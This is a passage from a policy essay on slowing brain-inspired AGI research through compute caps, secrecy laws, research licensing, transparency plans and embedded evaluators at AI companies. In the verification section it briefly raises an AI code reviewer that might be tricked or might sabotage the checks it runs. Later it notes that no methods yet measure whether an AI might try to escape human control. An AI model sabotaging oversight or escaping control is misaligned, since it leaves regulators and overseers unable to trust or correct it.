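Editors and conference organisers might achieve more by giving credit for safety work. Byrnes has called for a new research field devoted to designing reward functions, which he says AI researchers have neglected in favour of finding better ways to maximise rewards. A regular conference track on the subject would give young researchers a reason to enter the field.

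### Limits on computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a government might slow them down by restricting access to it. To estimate the effect, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total compute used for all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

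The transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. That machine was less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At the per-chip rate used earlier for sixteen H100s, one H100 could repeat all the experiments in about eleven hours.

Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation to develop. Many of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short test. One method for training across large clusters used hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

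Barnett then calculated which improvements researchers could still have developed under two kinds of cap. Limiting them to the speed of eight H100s would have blocked only about half, as would limiting their total operations to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The draft treaty described earlier allows sixteen H100s without monitoring, so its hardware limit would have blocked no more than about half of these improvements.

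These figures leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and much of the later work to confirm that an idea works at large scale. Counting them would make the caps look more effective. However, researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less computing power. The count also gives all 36 improvements equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the savings up to 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer took little computing power to discover, but DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the right balance. A strict cap might have prevented that work without delaying the transformer.

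Compute caps may affect language models more in future, because the experiments used to improve them are growing. The compute used to develop an improvement rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that took almost none. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical hardware for this work in 2028 to equal about 1,000 H100s. But if Byrnes is right that the important experiments in brain-inspired research use toy models, they would fit under almost any cap. Barnett also warns that scarcity could push researchers towards ideas that take less compute to develop and suit systems that take less compute to train. A strict cap might therefore encourage the search for an efficient method that worries Byrnes.

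The critic of Byrnes's essay gives a reason to expect more from caps on computing power. If the first versions of a new method work only on huge clusters, a cap would delay them and perhaps also the later versions that need less computing power.

### Byrnes's doubts about slowing research

Byrnes wants AGI to arrive later, but he is not sure existing campaigns are helping. They are mostly about language models, so researchers who want to replace language models can join them. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of research describes it in safe-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators too.

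Astera's programme fits this description. McCaleb presents brain-inspired AI as a route to "safe, efficient and aligned AGI" and says that open research serves progress better than "locking insights away". He points out that nobody can reliably interpret today's models or ensure that their goals stay the same in unfamiliar situations. But these weaknesses do not make a brain-like system safer. Byrnes expects it to be less safe, because it would keep learning from rewards that nobody yet knows how to design. Astera has also supported Byrnes's research since 2022, so it is paying both for the search and for some of the preparations in case the search succeeds.

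Funders could test claims that a new design is safer by asking applicants what reward function the system will have, and why it would still behave well after learning things its designers did not foresee. Byrnes believes that nobody has a good answer yet. An application without a good answer may still deserve money as science, but the funder should not count it as safety research.

Byrnes is even more pessimistic about regulation. He calls regulating people who experiment with toy models and post the results online "a hell of an ask", and thinks it is so unlikely to happen that discussing it is a waste of time. He cites the example of past US export restrictions on an algorithm, which failed to stop it from spreading and which he says were also unconstitutional.

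These objections are strongest against bans and licences, which would have to cover thousands of people in many countries. If one country stopped its research on the cortex, laboratories elsewhere could finish the work. Funding research on social instincts avoids this problem, because the results would be useful whoever built the first brain-like system, provided the developers used them. Byrnes expects developers' usual reward functions to fail as their systems approach human ability, and he hopes they will notice in time and look for a better one in the scientific literature.

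## Can an efficient training method be kept secret once it is found?

If governments cannot stop the search for a brain-like training method, they might still try to use knowledge controls, which are laws against publishing, exporting or passing on certain information, to keep the method from spreading. The United States has applied such controls to nuclear weapons, patents and encryption. They have worked best where the secret was useless without rare materials or large factories.

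A training method would be harder to protect than most military secrets. A finished model is an enormous file that a company can keep inside a data centre, but an engineer who understands a training method can write it down from memory at home. The paper that introduced the transformer is about a dozen pages long. If Byrnes is right that the brain's learning algorithm is simple, the core of a brain-like method might be just as short.

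Other people can also find the same idea independently. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ did not disclose his method for 24 years. But in 1977, only four years after his discovery, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the same method with no leak from GCHQ, and published it.

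### Nuclear secrets

In the United States, information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Nuclear weapons information is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it counts as classified from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, as Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the Act calls it Restricted Data. The term covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Disclosing Restricted Data is illegal if a person has reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign country.

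Officials have rarely used this power on private work. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, reported that they had used it only on SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. It then published a correction, because the Energy Department's head of classification remembered at least one other case, also a laser process.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the Act as a model for classifying AI research. They note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having one. Secrecy can explain only part of this, because a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to these materials and algorithms to nuclear science. If general AI could be trained on consumer hardware, millions of homes would already have the chips.

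Wartime physics offers a more encouraging example of secrecy. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Keeping that one result secret may have held back the German programme for the rest of the war, but only because the Germans failed to find it themselves.

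### The Progressive case

In 1979, the American government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that was about to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that public facts could become too dangerous to publish when combined. It was able to sue before publication because it had seen a draft.

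In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked the article with a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on "blind alleys". He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who had not fully accounted for how neutrons from one fission can set off more, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Other countries might eventually build the bomb anyway, but Warren considered the delay valuable in itself.

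The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. The same court's second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979) records its argument that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. Warren refused, and officials classified his ruling and would not let the defendants read all of it. Another newspaper then printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that explained the secret.

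The government dropped the case, the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may ban publication of nuclear information that a private person has worked out from public sources.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to people who have never worked for the government. When someone applies for a patent, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for one year, but the agency can renew it any number of times, according to the Federal Register (2025).

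The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 356 new ones imposed that year, up from 45 in 2020. None of the 356 applied to private inventors, although 25 of the previous year's orders did. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy 2018* calls orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they stop people from talking about their own work. Nobody had successfully challenged one in court by 2007, according to its *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly*.

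The Act would do little to contain an AI method because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. A researcher who wants everyone to have the method will post it online, and a company that doesn't want to share it can keep it as a trade secret. Orders against academics are also unpopular. In 1978, the National Security Agency obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

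### Encryption as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Even posting a program on the internet could count as export, because it made the program available to foreigners. The department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book with encryption programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same programs.

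The controls affected companies but did not stop knowledge of encryption from spreading. In the 1990s, Netscape sold a web browser abroad with deliberately weakened encryption. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, appeared in 1991 and soon spread outside the United States. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less strict export list in late 1996, and officials removed most limits on publicly available source code in 2000.

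By then, two academics had challenged the rules under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996, a federal trial court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the result two to one in May 1999, but that September the court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government announced plans to change its rules before the rehearing. A trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

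Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export controls on encryption because he wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course. He lost in the trial court, which considered source code "inherently functional". In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it did not decide whether the export controls were constitutional, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules. Byrnes's claim that past restrictions on an algorithm were unconstitutional therefore goes further than any appeals court ruling that still stands.

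The law on when code counts as protected speech remains unsettled. In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that wants to share files for 3D-printing guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges agreed code can be protected speech but found that the company had not shown its own code to be expressive. In June, the company argued in its *Application for Extension* (2026) to the Supreme Court that this ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts.

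Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but not the parameters of a trained model. An essay in Lawfare likewise argues that parameters are only instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. If this is right, the government could more easily stop someone from releasing one dangerous model than from publishing a method that lets thousands of people train their own.

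Mark and Scher think that to block publication of the method, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this once somebody had built a dangerous system, but would be unlikely to with only a promising toy model as evidence. Congress would also have to pass a new law, since the legal category of Restricted Data covers only nuclear matters.

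### How fast methods spread now

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. They also have models that outsiders have not seen, which were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The government can know as little as the public does. The institute says officials have no insight into the work of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, because it has never released a model.

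Competitors catch up quickly anyway. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

This gap is only a rough guide to how long a method stays secret. Developers can copy some of a competing model's abilities by training on its answers, without learning how it was trained. The method may therefore stay secret for longer than six months. On the other hand, Chinese developers have fewer chips, so they may understand a method long before they can use it at full scale. The shortage of chips would not hold them back if the method needed only a small cluster.

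The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, shows how much competitors can learn from a product alone. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It did not explain in detail how it had trained o1, but the release showed everyone that a method for training such a model existed. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a paper describing its method.

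A company would struggle to contain a method its staff already knew, even if it wanted to cooperate with the government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. By the end of the month, the department had lifted the restriction on Fable and let selected partners use Mythos. Officials could cut off foreign researchers' access to a model within hours, but they could not remove what those researchers knew about training one. The institute estimates that more than half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals.

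### The case for publishing everything

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, wants governments to require openness instead. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would monitor each other's large data centres and could jointly ban dangerous methods. Companies would have to make nearly all their research public, including algorithms and code. Only trained models and some other sensitive data would stay secret.

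The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would let anyone buy computing time in the research data centres and experiment on the latest models. To keep the models from leaking, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to copy, while a 100-kilobyte description of an algorithm would take a tenth of a second.

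The project also estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under stricter arrangements.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research centre | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except models and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Models, edited reports, and researchers going home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Models only; researchers may not leave or communicate | About 14% |

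These are very rough guesses, and the project would welcome better ones from security experts. Full publication does not reach 100% because some progress consists of things that are hard to copy, such as huge datasets. A compact learning algorithm would be among the easiest things to copy. The strictest arrangement would also require researchers to live on site, which might be possible for one government project but not for thousands of people experimenting with toy models.

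The project accepts that openness would help covert projects, but it worries more about bad regulation. If research were public, independent experts could check companies' safety claims, and it would be much harder for a company to train a model with hidden loyalties. Companies would also have less reason to search for risky new methods, because their competitors would immediately get those methods too.

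Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports this reasoning in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. When METR assessed the risks at four AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact what they had told it. For months, only a handful of METR employees could see all the answers. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security by asking the staff if they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Under full transparency, outsiders could find problems they had not thought to ask about. Cotra doubts full transparency will happen, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside audits.

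Cotra's examples come from large companies that METR can name and question. Openness would help much less against an unknown group that reads about a method needing little computing power and tries it. Plan A relies on control of large data centres to make publication safe, and that protection fails once small clusters are enough for training. The plan would slow algorithmic progress and favour methods that are hard to copy, but it concedes that a fundamentally new approach would reach any covert project immediately.

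A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore argued for nearly the opposite policy. Under it, only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, passing them on would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know any very efficient method and could use it without telling each other. One of the scenario's writers objected that restricting speech would make the public worse at judging AI risks, but did not rule out the idea if it had enough political support.

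Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to Plan A, raises a different objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Companies would publish new algorithms before the governments decided which ones to ban, so banned methods would accumulate in public for years. If a country then broke the agreement, it could use all of them almost at once, on far more computing power than exists today. China would also have caught up with American algorithms.

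Forethought would rather begin by limiting the growth of computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. It admits that algorithms would be more likely than chips to reach covert projects. To reduce that risk, it suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only at large scale or on special hardware.

Forethought has countries and companies with large data centres in mind. If one of the banned methods could run on a few dozen chips, anyone who had read the published method could break the rules. The duty to publish would need an exception for such methods, and somebody would have to apply it before publication, which would be difficult because a toy model may not look dangerous until someone else has improved it.

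### How much time secrecy could buy

Suppose 20 outside groups are working on related ideas, and each has a 2% chance of finding the method in a given year. The chance that none of them succeeds within a year is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and the average wait until one does is three years. Now suppose news of a breakthrough draws in another 180 groups with the same chance. The chance that all 200 fail for a year is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company that keeps its method secret while advertising the results may gain little time.

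If a researcher posts the method online, trying to keep it secret would delay its spread by almost no time. If a large company finds it as the next step in work that its competitors are also doing, the estimated gap between American and Chinese companies suggests that secrecy would delay others by around six months. AI could shorten this delay, because a company that used its best model to find the method should expect outsiders to have a similarly capable model a few months later, which they could use to look for the same method.

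Secrecy could delay others by several years if the idea is surprising and only a few people know it. GCHQ got a four-year delay in those circumstances. The discoverers would have to recognise the danger early, tell the government before telling their colleagues, and release no product that showed what the method could do. Investors would forgo large profits, so a company would probably need compensation or a legal order to hold the method back for long.

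Even a few months of secrecy could be valuable if Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow within about two years of the first impressive results. Governments could use the time to fix vulnerable computer systems or negotiate with other countries. But they would have to learn of the method before it became public, and no American law requires AI researchers to show officials their work before publishing it.

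## Could governments license research into general learning algorithms?

A licensing law could close that gap by requiring researchers to get official permission before they begin certain work. Governments already license work with dangerous pathogens, laboratory animals and nuclear material, where an inspector can look for a physical object. But a learning algorithm is a few pages of mathematics and code, so the law would have to describe an idea clearly enough for researchers to know when they need a licence.

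### How a licence would work

British law on animal experiments requires separate licences for the scientist, the programme of work and the place where it happens. A law on learning algorithms could use the same three levels. Licensing each experiment as well would be unworkable, because a machine-learning researcher can run dozens of small ones in a week. The most practical mix is probably to register laboratories, license projects, and require separate approval for a few kinds of experiment.

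Compute could not trigger the duty to apply, because the work might fit on one machine. Other triggers are possible:

- **The organisation.** Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls an organisation high-risk if it has the expertise and money for dangerous research, or if its lawful work closely resembles it. Such organisations would have to register whatever they were working on.
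- **The result.** A project would need a licence once a system that starts untrained learns several unrelated tasks with the same code, using less data than a published limit.
- **The saving.** A project would need a licence once a new method matches the best published one with, say, a fifth of the compute.

Researchers often cannot know whether an experiment will produce such a result or saving until they have run it. The law would therefore have to require them to stop and report when it does. It would also have to protect those who report promptly, or few would come forward.

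The licensing agency would need staff who can read a new algorithm and judge what it might lead to. Most people with that skill work for the companies and laboratories that would be applying for licenses. The agency would also hold many of the field's best unpublished ideas, which would make it a target for spies. It could clear routine applications quickly with automated screening and send difficult ones to a panel of outside scientists, and applicants could appeal.

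A licence for a promising project might require the laboratory to keep the system on computers without an internet connection, and to get approval before publishing the method or training a larger version. It could also require the laboratory to explain the system's reward function, which a funder might require too.

A laboratory could lose its licence for hiding results or running experiments without approval. Losing a licence would be a weaker punishment than in biology, where a pathogen laboratory that loses its registration must destroy its samples or hand them over. AI researchers would still know the method, so the law would also need fines or prison sentences for people who carried on without a licence.

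### The draft treaty's research rules

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which they must stop. Countries also could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Licensing would be one way to monitor controlled research.

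The treaty exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and "robotics for specific tasks", as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The commentary allows other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, to be added later if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so the two governments might have a month to agree that an obscure result in neuroscience was dangerous. A ban on connectomics would also stop the mapping of the hypothalamus and brainstem that Byrnes wants for safety reasons, so classifying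 connectomics as controlled would make more sense.

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that explains the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The United States and China would also place auditors in selected organisations, including former AI research organisations and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

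### Three hard cases

Suppose a company develops a method that lets a robot learn household chores from far fewer attempts. The same method might work for almost anything, even though the research looks like exempt work on a specific application. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley used an algorithm called Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour of practice. A later version learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and found diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

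A trigger based on results would handle this case better than one based on purpose. The company could study chores without a licence but would need one before it tried the same untrained algorithm on unrelated tasks. But the company could also publish the robot method without running that test, and leave someone else to discover how general the method was.

A computational model of the cortex is harder to classify. A university laboratory might model how the brain predicts the next sound in order to understand hearing disorders. Some such models only reproduce recorded brain activity, using connections that the researchers set by hand, while others start with random connections and learn. The law could require a licence for models that learn, but that would cover much ordinary neuroscience. If it covered only models that had mastered several unrelated tasks, the laboratory could publish a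 correct theory of cortical learning without a licence, and Byrnes considers that theory the dangerous part.

A faster optimiser is the easiest of the three to define. An optimiser is the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters at each step of training, and the treaty lists optimisers among the methods used to create the most advanced models. It is harder to decide how large an improvement should count. Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, described the optimiser Muon on a personal blog in 2024, after testing it in a contest to train a small language model quickly on eight H100s. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later reported that Muon roughly halved the compute needed for training compared with the usual optimiser.

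If a licensing law covered only improvements that at least halve the compute needed for training, ten smaller improvements of 1.3-fold each could still reduce that compute almost 14-fold. A law that also covered these smaller improvements would apply to much of machine learning, including work on medical images.

The treaty would avoid part of this problem by limiting training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques. Officials would then not have to predict which new techniques were dangerous. But this works only for runs that inspectors know about, and in the small-cluster stage a dangerous run might be too small to require inspection.

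### Checking what licensed laboratories do

Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, asks how governments could check that people are obeying limits on research. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established organisations that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or others with few resources. His paper lists 28 mechanisms. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would make violations less likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

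| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblower channels; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; search warrants and inspections; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on the use of chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed attestations; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI models; controlled workplaces |
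| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; monitoring of what models are used for; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can automate AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

A licensing agency would rely most on the mechanisms for declared organisations. A laboratory would begin by registering its research plan, as American scientists already do for clinical trials. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, because anyone doing banned research without registering it would clearly have broken the rules. But a plan may not reveal where the research will lead. For example, "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer,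 tested it mainly on translation.

Once work began, an AI system could read the laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only what inspectors needed to know, for instance that a program contained a new training algorithm, without revealing other trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the laboratory had submitted all its code, that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer was not itself trying to sabotage the checks. Scher still considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations. An AI reviewer might recognise that an algorithm was new without being able to tell whether it was dangerous, so a person would have to judge the cases it flagged.

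Resident auditors could talk to a company's staff and notice work that never appears in the official records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A company may worry, though, that auditors will take its secrets elsewhere. Having companies keep records for inspectors to request would be less intrusive but would provide weaker evidence.

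Attestations are the cheapest of these measures. Several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, would regularly sign a statement that their organisation was not doing or planning banned research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires American chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. But a company would still have to involve more people in any lie, and each could become a whistleblower.

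One mechanism for declared chips, inspecting the code they run, would help catch secret research until training needed only a small cluster. A secret laboratory that found a better method would want to use it on large, monitored clusters, where inspectors could spot the unfamiliar code. If a few dozen chips were enough to train the finished system, the laboratory would not need those clusters.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

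Two AI companies accepted a voluntary version of resident auditors in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive this access. Six of them have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

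The first findings appeared three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But the reviewers thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The arrangement therefore let evaluators disagree with the company publicly.

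According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could not show all its reasons because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because that evidence could help other AI developers. Redactions like these would help keep a dangerous method secret. A licensing agency could accept them in public reports as long as its own inspectors saw everything.

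OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

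The terms also let Apollo publish what employees say in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and argues that the programme falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from AI safety researchers.

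Both programmes depend on the company's consent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at Anthropic, and has only powers that the company can take back. A licensing law could solve the last problem by making access a condition of the licence, and could also set rules on conflicts of interest.

However, a law could not create scientific methods that don't yet exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Auditors for a licensing agency would sometimes have an easier job, because they could check whether a laboratory had registered an experiment without judging how dangerous its model was.

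### Lessons from dangerous pathogens

After a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by post in 1995, the US Congress ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous microbes and toxins, which regulators list as "select agents". It extended the controls to possession after the anthrax attacks of 2001. An organisation that keeps a select agent must now register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Some experiments, such as making certain agents drug-resistant, need separate approval. The list has more than 60 entries, and roughly 230 organisations have been registered in recent years.

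The rules made research more expensive but did not end it. Beatrice Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the funding spent per published paper on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus had risen two- to five-fold. A large AI company could afford a similar increase, but a university group might move to another subject. If that group was studying the hypothalamus or reward functions, licensing would have slowed safety research.

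Regulating by list also misses dangerous research on things that aren't listed. In 2017, news emerged that Canadian scientists had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail, at a cost of about $100,000. Horsepox was not a select agent, but the work suggested how someone might make smallpox, which was. This problem would be worse for a list of learning algorithms, because nobody can list an algorithm before someone invents it.

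The government's separate policy on dual-use research, which could help people do harm as well as good, applies to experiments based on what they might achieve. From 2012, it covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that could make a pathogen spread more easily or defeat a vaccine. In May 2024, the Biden administration published a broader policy and gave laboratories a year to prepare for it. The new policy covered many more pathogens and set stricter rules for those that might cause a pandemic.

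On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. The NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Scientists had to decide whether their work counted as dangerous while the definition was changing. A law on learning algorithms would probably need frequent changes too, so it should protect researchers who followed the agency's written advice.

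The dual-use policy also applies mainly through federal funding, so a private laboratory that takes no government money can fall outside it. Trump's order asked officials for a plan to close this gap. Brain-inspired AI has plenty of private money, so its licences would have to apply regardless of who funds the research. The government may also not know that a private laboratory exists. In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed private laboratory with vials labelled as infectious agents. A small AI project would probably be harder to notice, because it would not need freezers or a hose.

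### Who would comply

Licences would work best on companies. A start-up could hardly raise $500 million from well-known investors for openly illegal research, and its employees could report the work. Scher guesses that if a treaty made advanced AI research a crime, total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it would depend on whether people believed governments would enforce the ban. A licensing system that allowed some of the research would reduce effort by less.

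Licensing would be much harder to enforce against individuals. Scher expects rogue academics to make progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if they make any. A licensing law for brain-like AI would be intended to catch such new approaches. Researchers who wanted to obey would apply for a licence, and those who posted banned work online would reveal themselves, but by then others would have copied it. American courts might also reject a rule requiring permission to publish, for the free-speech reasons described in the previous section.

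A hostile state could give its own scientists permission to do this research. A treaty would help only if its members could detect one another's secret projects, and that work would fall to intelligence agencies rather than licensing officials.

Even a few groups that do not comply could undo much of the delay from licensing. In the invented example from the discussion of secrecy, 20 groups each had a 2% chance a year of finding the method, so the average wait until one of them found it was three years. If licences stopped 18 of them, the average wait would rise to about 25 years. If a hostile state then started a project with a 20% chance a year, the wait would fall to just over four years.

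## Could oversight of a small number of experts replace oversight of chips?

A licensing agency cannot inspect a group that never applies, but such a group still needs people who can do the research. If few people have the skill, governments could track them instead of chips. Scher cautiously argues that the ability to advance AI is rare, so the number of people worth monitoring is limited as long as humans drive most of the progress. A government that knew where its leading researchers worked, and on what, might notice a secret project without finding any of its hardware.

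### How many experts there are

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes several head counts, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to run the development of a leading model | Under 150 | The opinion of David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, in a 2025 interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
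| People at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Staff of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Employee totals for ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Website users, course enrolments and counts of programmers |

Luan was estimating how many people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That depends partly on who can manage a huge training run without wasting money, a skill that matters much less if a run costs a few thousand dollars.

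The figure of 5,000 starts from a count of the people credited on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers. The lists range from 168 names for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and total 2,708. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled that number to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that do not publish enough detail. Conference attendance is a less precise measure, since it can include students and count anyone who attends several conferences more than once.

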